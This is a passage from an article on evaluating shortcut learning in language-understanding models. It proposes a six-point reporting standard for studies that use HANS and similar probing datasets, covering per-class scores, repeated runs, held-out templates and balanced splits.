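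Researchers now test frontier models for other kinds of shortcut. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines science problems that models answer correctly by invalid routes instead of the intended reasoning. Measures to block these routes lowered the accuracy of frontier models by varying amounts. Such tests can reveal shortcuts in models that do well on HANS.

### A reporting standard

A study that claims to remove a shortcut without losing accuracy should report the following:

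1. Scores on the original test set and the probing dataset from the same trained models, with no retraining in between.
2. Accuracy on each class in both datasets, along with the average over classes. For HANS, this means six scores and a statement of how the study merged neutral and contradiction.
3. The mean and standard deviation over several runs, with equally careful tuning of the baseline. By the estimate above, about ten runs of each method give a margin of error of two points on HANS.
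4. The data used to choose settings, which should not include the final probing examples. HANS pairs from one template are nearly alike, so validation and test pairs should come from different templates.
5. Accuracy on a balanced split, where the shortcut carries no information about the label. Such a split exposes over-correction. In the worked example from the second section, a predictor that always answers against the shortcut would score 50% on it, and the shortcut-invariant predictor would score 80%.
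6. Results for at least one shortcut that the method did not target. For a method aimed at word overlap, this could be negation. If accuracy falls where negation is misleading, the model may have exchanged one shortcut for the other.
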